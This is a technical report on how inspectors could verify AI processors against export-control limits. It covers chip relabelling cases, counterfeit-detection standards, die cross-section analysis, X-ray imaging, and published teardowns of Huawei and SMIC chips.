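Smugglers have already relabelled AI processors, according to American prosecutors. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025) describes a complaint against the owner of a New York technology company, which alleges that people working for him replaced the Nvidia labels on processors in US warehouses with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the goods for export as generic computer parts. In a related case, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s with falsified shipping papers.

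In a second set of charges, prosecutors allege that three men sent servers to China and put thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse in their place. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker preparing for a Commerce Department inspection by using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. Checking serial numbers against a list might not have caught the replicas, but switching one on would have.

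The most skilful published forgeries involve gaming graphics cards. heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* describes a repair specialist who received a broken card that appeared to be an Nvidia RTX 4090. Someone had mounted a processor from the older RTX 3000 series on a genuine 4090 board and engraved it with the 4090 chip's designation, AD102-300-A1. The specialist, who transplants such chips himself, did not notice at first. Under a microscope he saw a spot of glue and some missing components, and he identified the processor's generation from the capacitors around it. He thought only a factory could have done such good work.

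The two processors are also nearly the same size, at 628 and 608 square millimetres, according to TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam*. If both were square, their sides would differ by about 0.4 mm, which is hard to see but measurable with calipers on an exposed die. In another case, three of four cards that a customer sent for repair were fakes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician*.

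### How often laboratories catch fakes

The electronics industry has a standard for detecting counterfeit parts, AS6171, from the engineering body SAE International. Azarian (2022), who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, explains how it works in *SAE AS6171*. The standard lists 69 defects that may indicate a counterfeit, such as traces of an earlier marking or a missing wire. A laboratory chooses its tests according to the risk. A score called counterfeit defect coverage gives the average confidence that the chosen tests would detect the relevant defects.

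For complex parts at moderate risk, the target confidence is 65 per cent. The example set of tests includes visual inspection, measurement, a flat X-ray image, a basic electrical test, and X-ray fluorescence, which identifies metals from the X-rays they emit when irradiated. It also includes opening some of the parts, so even this middling target is based on more than tests of sealed packages.

Laboratories vary in how well they carry out the tests. Foster (2022), of the US Defense Logistics Agency, summarised exercises in which several laboratories examined the same components. Rates of false positives and false negatives reached 64 per cent, and typical error rates were above 10 per cent, which makes these tests far less reliable than laboratory analysis of uranium. Laboratories with high staff turnover were less accurate, and results improved from year to year as the organisers gave feedback.

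A blind study at the University of Maryland gave a more favourable result. The organisers sent laboratories a mixture of authentic parts, relabelled parts and clones (unauthorised copies). Richman (2022) reports that the laboratories differed substantially in the defects they found, but concludes that the standard is effective when laboratories follow it. Visual inspection worked particularly well for every part tested. Some participants instead compared the parts' electrical behaviour, which accurately separated authentic parts from counterfeits, although Richman thinks the method needs more development.

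This kind of comparison could help an inspector decide whether two chips are the same. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) describes a test with a portable network analyser, an instrument that sends radio-frequency signals into a circuit and measures what comes back. The test distinguished several artificially aged microcontrollers from new ones. The inspector would still need a chip of known identity as a reference.

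Testing a batch for counterfeits can be quick and inexpensive. *Counterfeit Mitigation*, from the testing company Micross, advertises full testing to a similar standard, AS6081, in as little as three days. *Counterfeit Component Testing, Inspection & Certification Programs*, from its competitor NTS, quotes $800 to $2,000 for a typical batch of fewer than 200 components. These are sales claims, and neither company was pricing CT scans of large AI processors.

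AS6171 has a more basic limitation for treaty inspection. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) warns that "No amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic", because this would require an unbroken record of custody back to the manufacturer. *How To Spot A Counterfeit Part*, from ERAI, which tracks suspect components, says the laboratory must pass a part unless the evidence gives reasonable confidence that it is counterfeit. Unlike BIS's foundry rule, this errs towards wrongly clearing parts.

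Someone evading a chip limit wants a powerful chip to look weak, whereas counterfeiters usually make a cheap part look expensive. Relabeling a finished chip may leave the same traces of sanding and engraving in both cases. But a manufacturer working with its government could print the false name on the package at the factory, leaving no earlier marking, so success at detecting counterfeits is a poor guide to how well inspectors would detect deception by a state. If the owner wants to deceive inspectors, markings can't establish whether a chip is above or below any limit.

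### What the package can settle

Inspecting the package can practically settle whether separately shipped memory falls under 3A090.c. All current HBM is over that limit, so the inspector only has to confirm that the part is HBM. A CT scan would show the stack of dies and the thousands of vertical copper connections through them, which ordinary memory lacks.

Counting HBM stacks can put an upper bound on memory bandwidth. The January 2026 limit is 6,500 GB/s, and the fastest HBM3E stacks reach about 1,200 GB/s each. A chip with five such stacks and no other memory could reach no more than about 6,000 GB/s, so an inspector could conclude that it is below the limit. Six stacks could provide about 7,200 GB/s, so the count alone would not show whether the chip is above or below the limit.

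Calculating the bound requires knowing the memory generation. HBM4, the next generation, reaches 2,000 GB/s or more per stack, so four stacks would be enough to exceed the limit. A CT scan might distinguish HBM4 by its connections, since it has twice as many data lines as earlier generations.

A high stack count doesn't prove that a chip is over the limit. AMD's MI325X has eight HBM3E stacks, which could provide 9,600 GB/s, but AMD runs them more slowly and the total is about 6,000 GB/s. A manufacturer may also leave a stack unconnected, or fill an empty place with a blank piece of silicon to keep the package flat. Memory capacity has a similar upper bound, which is the number of stacks times the number of dies in each times the largest capacity available for a die of that size.

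X-rays can measure the die area needed to calculate performance density. Nvidia's H20 has a die of 814 square millimetres and would reach the density limit at 740, so an inspector would have to underestimate both the length and the width by nearly 5 per cent to misclassify it. TPP has to come from another source, because die area is a poor guide to speed. The H200's die is the same size as the H20's, but its TPP is almost seven times as high.

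If the inspector knows the process, the area also limits how many transistors the chip can have. Ahmad and Wagner put the newest process of the Chinese manufacturer SMIC at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, 30 billion transistors need about 265 square millimetres, so a package with a smaller logic area would be under the foundry rule's figure. But X-ray scans of whole packages can't resolve individual transistors, which are tens of nanometres across, so the inspector would have to accept the stated process without checking it or open the package and use an electron microscope.

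## What does a die analysis measure, and with what error?

An inspector who opens the package can photograph the silicon and measure its transistors, then use those measurements to work out the manufacturing process and estimate the number of transistors. BIS chose these two physical properties for the foundry rule. The examination destroys the chip. The laboratory photographs the whole die but examines very little of it in fine detail, because it cuts only a few slices, each at most a few micrometres wide.

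SemiAnalysis's teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030, the phone processor whose memory the last section described, is a good public example. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process, with the MediaTek Helio G99, a chip for cheap phones that TSMC makes on its N6 process. Neither is an AI processor, but a laboratory would follow the same steps to analyze one.

### From the package to the cross-section

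The analyst starts by taking the package apart. Heat melts the solder that holds a lid or a memory package in place, and hot acid dissolves the plastic around the die. In the Kirin, the memory sits on top of the processor, so it has to come off first.

Layers of metal wiring cover the transistors on a bare die (14 layers in the Kirin). The analyst can etch the wiring away and photograph the die under an optical microscope, or photograph it from the back in infrared light, which passes through silicon. Either way, a computer joins many small pictures into one die photograph, which gives the die's area, any markings on it and the outlines of its main blocks.

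Identifying the blocks takes some skill. Cache, the fast memory on the processor die, looks like a regular grid, and identical processor cores look like copies of each other. Analysts also compare the die with photographs of earlier chips. Ahmad and Wagner used a picture of the previous chip, the Kirin 9020, taken by another die photographer, Kurnal. The two dies have nearly the same area, but Huawei fitted six graphics units into the newer one instead of four, and each unit is about 28 per cent smaller. Ahmad and Wagner could not tell from the photograph whether Huawei had changed the design of the smallest processor cores.

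To see how a circuit works, the analyst strips the die one layer at a time and photographs each layer in a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons over the surface and builds a picture from the electrons that come back. An SEM can resolve details of a few nanometres, enough to see individual wires. By stacking the pictures, the analyst can trace which transistor connects to which. This is slow, and an analyst who only wants to identify the manufacturing process can skip it.

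A cross-section shows the manufacturing process best. The analyst uses a focused beam of ions to cut out a slice of the die, typically less than 100 nm thick, and puts it in a transmission electron microscope (TEM), which sends electrons through the slice. A cut across the fins of the transistors shows the spacing of the fins, the height of the circuit rows and alternate layers of wiring. A cut at right angles to that one shows the spacing of the gates and the remaining layers of wiring.

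The analyst identifies materials with energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS), because a microscope picture shows only shapes. The electron beam knocks electrons out of atoms in the slice, and the atoms then give off X-rays whose energy depends on the element. A map of these X-rays can show, for example, which wires are copper. It can also help distinguish the two kinds of transistor in a modern chip, because manufacturers usually put germanium in one of them.

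### The Kirin 9030 and the Helio G99

Analysts identify a process mainly from three lengths. The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next. The metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next, and it is usually smallest in the lowest wiring layer. The cell height is the height of a standard cell, a small ready-made circuit that does one simple job. Designers build logic by laying out these cells in rows. All the cells in a row have the same height, so a process with a lower cell height fits more rows into the same area.

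| Measurement | Kirin 9030 (SMIC N+3) | Helio G99 (TSMC N6) |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | about 140 mm² | about 29 mm² |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Smallest metal pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Fin pitch | 30 to 32 nm | 34 nm |
| Fin height to width | about 9.5 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| Transistor density | 113.4 million per mm² | 107.7 million per mm² |

The smallest metal pitch alone is a poor guide to how advanced a process is. Ahmad and Wagner note that the Kirin's is about 10 per cent tighter than the one in Intel's newest processors, although SMIC's process is several generations behind Intel's. The lowest wires only connect transistors inside a cell, so a tight pitch there is weak evidence about the rest of the chip.

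To compare whole processes, Ahmad and Wagner use a formula known as the Bohr metric. It averages the transistor densities of two common cells. One is a NAND gate, the simplest building block of logic, and the other is a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit:

Density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop ÷ its area)

The weights represent a realistic mix of NAND gates and flip-flops in a processor. If a NAND gate has 4 transistors and is 3 gate pitches wide, it covers 3 × 57 nm × 228 nm, or 0.039 square micrometres, on the Kirin, which gives 102.6 million transistors per square millimetre. A flip-flop with an assumed 32 transistors and a width of 19 gate pitches gives 129.6 million. The weighted average is 0.6 × 102.6 + 0.4 × 129.6, or 113.4 million. With a cell height of 240 nm instead of 228 nm, the average is 107.7 million.

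Both results match the published densities to the last decimal, so these are almost certainly the cells that Ahmad and Wagner used. The whole difference in density between the two processes therefore comes from a 12 nm difference in cell height. The smallest metal pitch isn't in the formula, though tighter wiring makes it easier to build a shorter cell.

### How far off the lengths could be

The IAEA publishes the error that an ordinary laboratory should achieve when measuring uranium. Nobody publishes an equivalent for die analysis, so an inspector has to infer the likely error from published work.

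Die area is the easiest quantity to measure. An optical microscope can locate the edge of a die to within a few micrometres, and the Kirin's die is nearly 12,000 micrometres across if it is roughly square. The error in the area is then well under 1 per cent, which is smaller than a portable detector's error in measuring uranium.

The tiny lengths inside the die are harder to measure. Ahmad and Wagner took their fin measurements from "a handful of cuts" and ask readers to treat the absolute numbers as approximate. Two of their results for the G99 allow a rough check, since TSMC's processes are better known than SMIC's. They measured a fin pitch of 34 nm. Published figures usually put the fin pitch of N6's parent process at 33 nm, and TSMC did not directly shrink the pitches for N6. The 3 per cent difference was stable across the area they sampled, so it could be a real feature of this chip.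 They also measured the pitch of one wiring layer at about 43 nm where they expected about 40, a discrepancy of about 8 per cent. They attribute this to sparse wiring in that spot, which leaves gaps that make the average spacing look larger.

Regular structures can be measured more precisely because the analyst can measure across many repeats and divide. In a picture 562.5 nm wide, which contains nearly ten gate pitches, this reduces a 1 nm error at the edges to about 0.1 nm per pitch. Dividing doesn't reduce any systematic error in the microscope's magnification, but analysts can correct for much of that error by photographing the silicon crystal, whose atomic spacing is precisely known.

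If the gate pitch and cell height were each measured 3 per cent too small, the calculated density would be about 6 per cent too high, which is more than the 5 per cent gap between N+3 and N6. The comparison between the two chips is more reliable than either figure alone, because a scale error in the same microscope would affect both and mostly cancel out. Ahmad and Wagner likewise trust the relative gap in their fin measurements more than the individual numbers.

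A cut can also land in the wrong place. Ahmad and Wagner cut into the Kirin to find out whether its graphics units used a different type of standard cell. They found rows with three fins of one polarity and five of the other, which looked like a new kind of logic. They might have reported a cell type that didn't exist if EDS hadn't shown that the cut had missed the logic and gone through a block of memory beside it.

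The misplaced cut turned out to be useful. SMIC's machines can't print lines 32 nm apart directly, so the factory prints wider lines, coats their sides with a thin film, removes the lines and keeps the film. This leaves two lines for every one printed, and doing it twice leaves four. From the processor cores alone, the analysts could explain the fins by an odd scheme with two printed spacings, 120 and 110 nm. The memory had a more complex pattern of fins, and a single spacing of 128 nm, divided by four, explained both patterns. With fewer cuts, the incorrect two-spacing explanation would have remained possible.

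American and allied controls have kept the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China, so a government might want to know whether a chip was made with one. Ahmad and Wagner say they can distinguish double from quadruple patterning from their cross-sections, but cannot determine the wavelength of the light, and they do not assign any layer to EUV. Their description of N+3 as a process without EUV relies on other knowledge of SMIC's equipment.

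A second laboratory, TechInsights, examined the Kirin 9030 when outsiders were unsure whether its process was a 5 nm one, a 6 nm one or an improved version of SMIC's earlier N+2. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, its measurements confirmed N+3, which it calls a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7 nm-class process and significantly less dense than commercial 5 nm. TechInsights says its newer analysis goes further, reconstructing the full set of lithography masks and documenting the patterning technology at each layer. That would take many more cuts, and only its customers can see the details, so outsiders can't check how firmly the evidence supports the findings for each layer.

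It is encouraging that two laboratories agree on the process. But SMIC has not published a roadmap with official dimensions for "N+3" that their findings could be compared with. The laboratories apply SMIC's name to what they find.

Measurement error hardly matters for the foundry rule, because a single good cross-section of the logic shows whether the transistors have fins. The Kirin's fins are several times taller than they are wide, so no plausible error could make the transistors look flat.

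### From density to a transistor count

BIS estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying its die area by its transistor density. For the Kirin 9030, 140 mm² at 113.4 million transistors per mm² gives about 15.9 billion, a little over half of the foundry rule's 30 billion threshold. If the true density were 10 per cent higher, the estimate would rise only to 17.5 billion.

The result is meant as a ceiling. The formula assumes that standard cells fill the die edge to edge, and no real design achieves this. Designers leave gaps so that there is room for the wires, and the circuits that drive the chip's external connections are much less dense than logic. Caches show how large the shortfall can be. Ahmad and Wagner compared the size of the Kirin's cache blocks with the size of a single memory cell and found that the blocks reached between 59 and 66 per cent of their theoretical density.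 The rest of the space goes to the circuits that read and write the cells. (The cell sizes behind these percentages are estimates, since the memory that the analysts actually cut through was of another type.)

The result is similar for the whole die of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia puts its transistor count at 80 billion, and the die measures 814 square millimetres, so the average density is about 98 million transistors per square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner give a density of about 138 million for TSMC's 5 nm process, from which Nvidia's process is derived. The H100's average density is thus about 70 per cent of the formula's figure.

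But a chip that consisted mostly of cache could exceed its ceiling. Memory cells are so compact that a cache can hold more transistors per square millimetre than logic, even with a third of its area taken up by other circuits. The Kirin's largest cache stores 25.5 mebibits per square millimetre. An ordinary memory cell uses six transistors for each bit, so the cache holds about 160 million transistors per square millimetre, well above 113.4 million.

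This doesn't change the verdict on the Kirin. If the entire die were cache of this kind, it would have about 22.5 billion transistors, which is still below 30 billion. It does change the size at which an inspector should start to worry about other chips. On SMIC's N+3 process:

- A logic die smaller than about 187 square millimetres is below 30 billion transistors even if cache fills all of it.
- A die larger than about 380 square millimetres is probably above the line, because it would pass 30 billion at the 70 per cent that the H100 reaches.
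- Between those sizes, the answer depends on how much of the die is cache and how tightly the designer packed the rest.

An inspector could narrow the range in between by measuring the area of each block in the die photograph and using separate densities for logic, cache and external connections. Most data-centre processors don't need this. For example, a die the size of the H200's, made on N+3, would have about 65 billion transistors even at 70 per cent of the formula's density. The difficult cases would be medium-sized dies, which a designer could choose deliberately, and packages with several dies, where the inspector has to add up the logic in all of them.

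### Counting arithmetic units

An inspector could in principle calculate a die's TPP by counting the arithmetic units in the silicon, but could not determine the die's speed from its area or process.

The inspector would start from the die photograph and count the copies of the compute block that makes up most of an AI processor. They would then strip the layers of one block and look for its multipliers, which are recognisable by their rows of identical adding circuits. The total is the number of multipliers per block times the number of blocks. The inspector would also have to trace the wiring of at least one multiplier to find out which bit lengths it can handle, because BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

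Counting the blocks is easy, and for large blocks the error is practically zero. Counting what is inside them is much harder. In the Kirin's AI processor, Ahmad and Wagner could see that Huawei had gone from one small core to two, alongside one larger core, but the number of cores doesn't determine how many multiplications each can do per clock cycle. The photograph would also include any units the maker has disabled.

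A die image does not show clock speed. The maker sets it, usually in firmware, according to how much power the chip may use and how well the system cools it, so the same die can run at very different speeds.

The Kirin's graphics processor shows how this affects an estimate. It has six units and its predecessor has four, so an analyst who only counted units would expect it to be 50 per cent faster. Its clock is also 11 per cent faster, which raises the expected gain to about 67 per cent (1.5 × 1.11). The gains in two benchmark programs were 70 and 79 per cent, so the estimate from the unit count alone was too low in both. The estimate that included the clock was close in the first but too low in the second, presumably because Huawei had also improved the units.

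The imaginary chip in the first section, with 100,000 16-bit units, has a TPP of exactly 4,800, the legal limit, at 1.5 billion pulses a second. At 1 billion pulses a second its TPP would be 3,200, and at 2 billion it would be 6,400. An inspector who counted every unit correctly but didn't know the pulse rate could not tell whether the chip was above or below the limit.

The inspector could put an upper bound on the clock speed. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 runs at 2.75 GHz, and data-centre processors usually run much more slowly, so a faster AI processor made on the same process would be surprising. At 2.75 GHz, it takes about 54,500 such units to reach a TPP of 4,800. The inspector could clear a chip with fewer units from the count alone. For a chip with more, somebody has to switch it on and measure the clock speed. A chip may not sustain its stated clock speed. In tests, two of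 the Kirin's three types of processor core failed to hold their rated maximum, but this wouldn't affect a chip's TPP because BIS's definition uses the theoretical peak.

### How often analysts misread a chip

Counting multipliers or tracing circuits requires software that can recognise standard cells in thousands of microscope images. Researchers in Bochum, Germany, tested how reliably software can do this as a way to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made to a chip between the design and the finished product.

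Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the 2023 trial led by Endres Puschner and Steffen Becker. The team had four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, and the design files for all of them. A colleague, Thorben Moos, could not alter the finished chips, so he made 40 small changes to the design files. The others then had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were. They prepared the chips with chemicals and polishing, took several thousand SEM images of the lowest layers and had software compare each standard cell with the design.

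They found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all on the 28 nm chip. The software also wrongly flagged about 500 untouched cells out of more than 1.5 million, or about 0.03 per cent. Dirt caused some of the errors, since a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The team expected better results with a clean room and microscopes designed for imaging chips.

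Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, including Becker and Moos, analysed the same images again with a new method in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and checked whether another type of cell fitted the dots better than the type named in the design. The table covers the 24 changes in which Moos had replaced one cell with another. The 2023 team had found all 16 other changes.

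| Chip | Replaced cells | Found in 2023 | False positives in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False positives in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The new method found every replaced cell, including the three that the first team had missed. It produced many false positives at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright spots in the images for vias. The result is also less independent than the first team's, because the images and designs had been public for three years and the group was not working blind. Because the sample is small, finding all 24 changes is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12 per cent.

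Dorschel and colleagues also found that a few types of cell with different functions look identical in such images, so better software can't remove every error. They note that imaging methods sensitive to the chemical treatment of the silicon might distinguish some of these cells, but would cost much more.

The computing for the 28 nm chip took about a day on a laptop, most of it spent finding the vias, and a person needed another two to four hours to check the results. The 90 nm chip took about five hours in all. These times exclude chip preparation and imaging, which need expensive equipment and many hours of skilled work.

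Checking a chip against a limit is easier than searching it for a hidden change in one way, because a few misread cells would spoil the search but would not noticeably affect a count of billions of transistors or thousands of multipliers. It is harder in other ways. The Bochum team had the design files, which the owner of a suspect chip is unlikely to hand over. An AI processor is also several process generations beyond 28 nm, where the first team began to miss changes. At an error rate of 0.03 per cent, a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false positives, so an inspector could realistically examine only one compute block closely and would have to rely on the others being copies.

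### X-ray images of whole chips

It would be better to see all the layers at once without stripping them. An electron microscope can't do this because electrons don't travel far enough into the material. X-rays do, but no X-ray lens can focus them well enough to show a modern transistor.

Ptychography does not need a lens to form an image. Researchers move the sample through a narrow X-ray beam in steps small enough that the illuminated spots overlap, and record how the X-rays scatter at each step. A computer then works out which structure would produce all the recorded patterns. Repeating this at many angles gives a three-dimensional image, as in a CT scan. The method works best with the intense X-rays of a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator hundreds of metres around.

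In 2017 a team at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute, imaged part of an Intel chip at a resolution of 15 nm, which is fine enough to see wires but too coarse for the smallest parts of a transistor. The region was 10 micrometres in diameter, according to *SLS-2*, an overview of plans to upgrade the synchrotron. The team then spent years looking for what limited the resolution. EPFL's *X-ray world record* explains that the cause was a slight wobble of the X-ray beam. By replacing each long exposure with many short ones and sorting them by the beam's position, the team reached 4 nm in 2024.

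The team used an ion beam to cut the 2024 sample, which was less than 5 micrometres across, out of a commercial chip, although researchers often call the method non-destructive. Recording the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that the synchrotron's upgrade could in theory reduce this to about an hour.

Other groups have imaged larger pieces with less detail. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) reports a 12.5-hour scan at Argonne National Laboratory of a 25 by 93 micrometre piece of a 16 nm chip. *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) reports a scan of a cube with 20-micrometre sides in less than three hours at a British synchrotron.

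The table scales these results up to a die the size of the Kirin 9030's, assuming a single instrument running continuously at the published speed. The times include only data recording. The figure for the 2024 image is based on an assumed sample area of about 20 square micrometres of the chip.

| Experiment | Area of chip | Time | Time for 140 mm² at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne, 2022 | 2,340 µm² | 12.5 hours | about 85 years |
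| Batey and colleagues, 2022 | 400 µm² | under 3 hours | up to 120 years |
| Swiss Light Source, 2024 (4 nm) | about 20 µm² | 40 hours | about 33,000 years |
| Swiss Light Source after its upgrade, in theory | about 20 µm² | 1 hour | about 800 years |

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence agencies, started a programme called RAVEN in the 2010s to image every layer of a 10 nm chip, over one square centimetre, in less than 25 days. Argonne's scan was about 900 times too slow for that target. Aidukas, a member of the Swiss team, and his colleagues still wrote in 2025 that high-resolution X-ray methods are too slow for large-scale inspection of chips. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) proposes saving time by exploiting the regular layout of chips, in which nearly all lines run in one of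 two directions.

Laminography avoids the need to cut out a small sample by tilting a flat piece of chip and rotating it in the beam. It has reached a resolution of 19 nm on a 16 nm chip. But the slanted view misses some information, and *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports that the layers remain partly ambiguous even after intensive scanning.

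Few countries have a synchrotron, and an inspectorate might not want to send a disputed chip to somebody else's. Laboratory instruments are improving but are still far behind synchrotrons. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built around an electron microscope. The electrons produce X-rays when they strike a thin layer of platinum on the back of the sample. With a new detector, the team imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for the old one. The team thinks two hours would have been enough for an image of similar quality.

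The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, which was fine enough for the 160 nm wires on that chip. The Kirin's gates are 57 nm apart, so they would blur together. Fonseca and colleagues report that commercial X-ray scanners resolve only 300 nm to 1 micrometre. Their own sample was also not intact, because they had thinned it until only six circuit layers were left.

For now, X-rays can't replace cross-sections in judging a whole chip, but they could settle narrower disputes. If two laboratories disagreed about the number of multipliers in a compute block, a synchrotron scan of one small part of the block would show every layer of the circuit in its original position, so neither would have to rely on the other's polishing.

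## What have teardowns of Huawei chips found?

The Chinese phone and telecoms equipment maker Huawei has been under US sanctions since 2019. The US tightened them in 2020, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September that year (Fortune, *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, 2024). Huawei has since said little about who makes its processors or which manufacturing process they use, so commercial laboratories have bought its products and taken them apart.

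Laboratories' findings on Huawei chips since 2022 are the best public record of how die analysis performs when the owner doesn't help. Judging that record requires knowing what people believed before each teardown, what the laboratory found, how long after the first sale it published, and whether a second laboratory agreed.

### SMIC's first 7 nm chips

The earliest finding came in mid-2022, when TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC appeared to have used 7 nm technology to make a small bitcoin-mining chip sold by a company called MinerVa. The last SMIC process TechInsights had seen was 14 nm, according to Abt's *SMIC's Next Generation Process*. The chip had been shipping since July 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*, so the finding came about a year after shipping began.

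People in the industry were less surprised than journalists. Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that they had long known of customers sending SMIC finished designs for its near-7nm process.

TechInsights' measurements also left room for argument about whether SMIC's process should be called 7 nm. TechInsights thought that its first images showed a close copy of TSMC's 7 nm process, and its follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, found many similarities between the two. But Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that the SMIC chip had the same gate pitch and main metal pitch as TSMC's older 10 nm process, and a larger fin pitch. Jones was discussing TechInsights' figures, so the dispute was about the label and not the measurements. The label would make no difference under BIS's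 foundry rule, which starts at 16/14 nm, but it could have decided whether the chip broke a treaty that banned "7 nm or better".

A year later, at the end of August 2023, Huawei introduced the Mate 60 Pro phone without warning. TechInsights had a first analysis of its processor, the Kirin 9000S, within 24 hours. The die measured 107 square millimetres, 2 per cent more than the older Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on its 5 nm process. TechInsights identified SMIC as the maker from features on the die. Its first measurements put the process between SMIC's 14 nm and the industry's 5 nm, and it then used the gate, fin and lower metal pitches to narrow this to a version of 7 nm called N+2. The French market research firm Yole Group also named SMIC and the same process in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*.

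PhoneArena's *Tipster says 7nm Kirin 9000s made by SMIC is really 5nm Kirin* reports that a poster on X disputed this, claiming that the chip was really a Kirin 9000 from 2020 with a new name. An inspector could easily encounter such a claim, but the measurements contradict it. The features on the 9000S are larger than those of a 5 nm chip, and the 2 per cent difference in die area exceeds the measurement error.

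### Rumours of a Chinese 5 nm chip

After the Mate 60 Pro, observers were ready to believe in further advances. Around the end of 2023, Huawei released a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a processor called the Kirin 9006C. TechHQ's *Huawei* reported that Huawei's website described it as a 5 nm chip. Some people guessed that SMIC had made it.

TechInsights dismantled the laptop for Bloomberg News and found that TSMC had made the chip, which ended the speculation roughly a month after the launch. As evidence, TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that the die has the same wiring layers and process as the Kirin 9000, and that the packaging date is week 35 of 2020. That week ended on 30 August, about two weeks before TSMC stopped supplying Huawei.

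Huawei's "5 nm" figure was therefore accurate, and the rumour was wrong only about the maker. The packaging date mattered as much as the process, because a TSMC chip packaged in 2023 would have been evidence that somebody had broken the sanctions. This chip was packaged in August 2020, so it was old stock.

A leak had described the next phone processor, the Kirin 9020 of late 2024, as a 6 nm chip, but Sohail's *Huawei Uses SMIC's 7nm Process For The New Kirin 9020* reported that closer examination showed SMIC's 7 nm process again. Ahmad and Wagner also place it on N+2, although they worked from Kurnal's photograph and did not take a chip apart.

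In May 2025 Huawei launched the MateBook Fold laptop with another new processor, the Kirin X90. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (23 June 2025) found that SMIC had made the chip on N+2, the process used for the Mate 60 Pro's processor almost two years earlier. The Standard's *Huawei's new laptop uses older China made chip* describes widespread earlier speculation that SMIC had used N+3, which people then regarded as equivalent to 5 nm.

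TechInsights also inferred from the X90 laptop that SMIC probably could not yet produce a 5 nm equivalent at scale. Less than six months later, it found a chip made with SMIC's N+3 process in a phone on general sale. Its analysis of the X90 still holds, but one laptop was weak evidence of what else SMIC could make.

### TSMC dies in Huawei's AI processors

The most consequential teardown was of the Ascend 910B, a processor that Huawei sells for AI data centres. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the American rules changed in 2020. According to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*, TechInsights released a die analysis on 9 October 2024 that found a TSMC-made die in the processor. Huawei had been selling the 910B for a year or more by then.

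TSMC learned on 11 October that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had reached Huawei, a Taiwanese official told the news agency AFP, whose report Fortune carried. It stopped shipments to the customer and notified the American and Taiwanese governments. Bloomberg made the finding widely known on 22 October. (TweakTown says that TSMC heard of it only on 23 October, but that is the day on which TSMC made a public statement.)

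Taiwan's economics ministry said only that the customer was an old one. Reuters then named Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024) relays Reuters' report that Sophgo had ordered chips identical to the one in the 910B. Sophgo is an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining equipment, and neither Sophgo nor Huawei answered requests for comment, according to Chinascope (2024).

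This result depended on both the laboratory and the foundry. An analyst can recognise TSMC's process from the dimensions and materials of a die, but the die does not necessarily identify the company that ordered it. A foundry holds the design data for every chip it makes, so TSMC could look for a matching order. TSMC could also confirm the result from its own records as the manufacturer, which a second teardown could not do.

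TSMC had made the dies without realising where they would go. The American government responded in November by ordering it to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or less to China, according to Harrison (2024) in *The Chip Blockade Tightens*. BIS published the foundry rule two months later. TSMC also faced a possible fine of $1 billion, Tom's Hardware reported in *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*. Notebookcheck, another technology site, wrote as if TSMC had already been fined.

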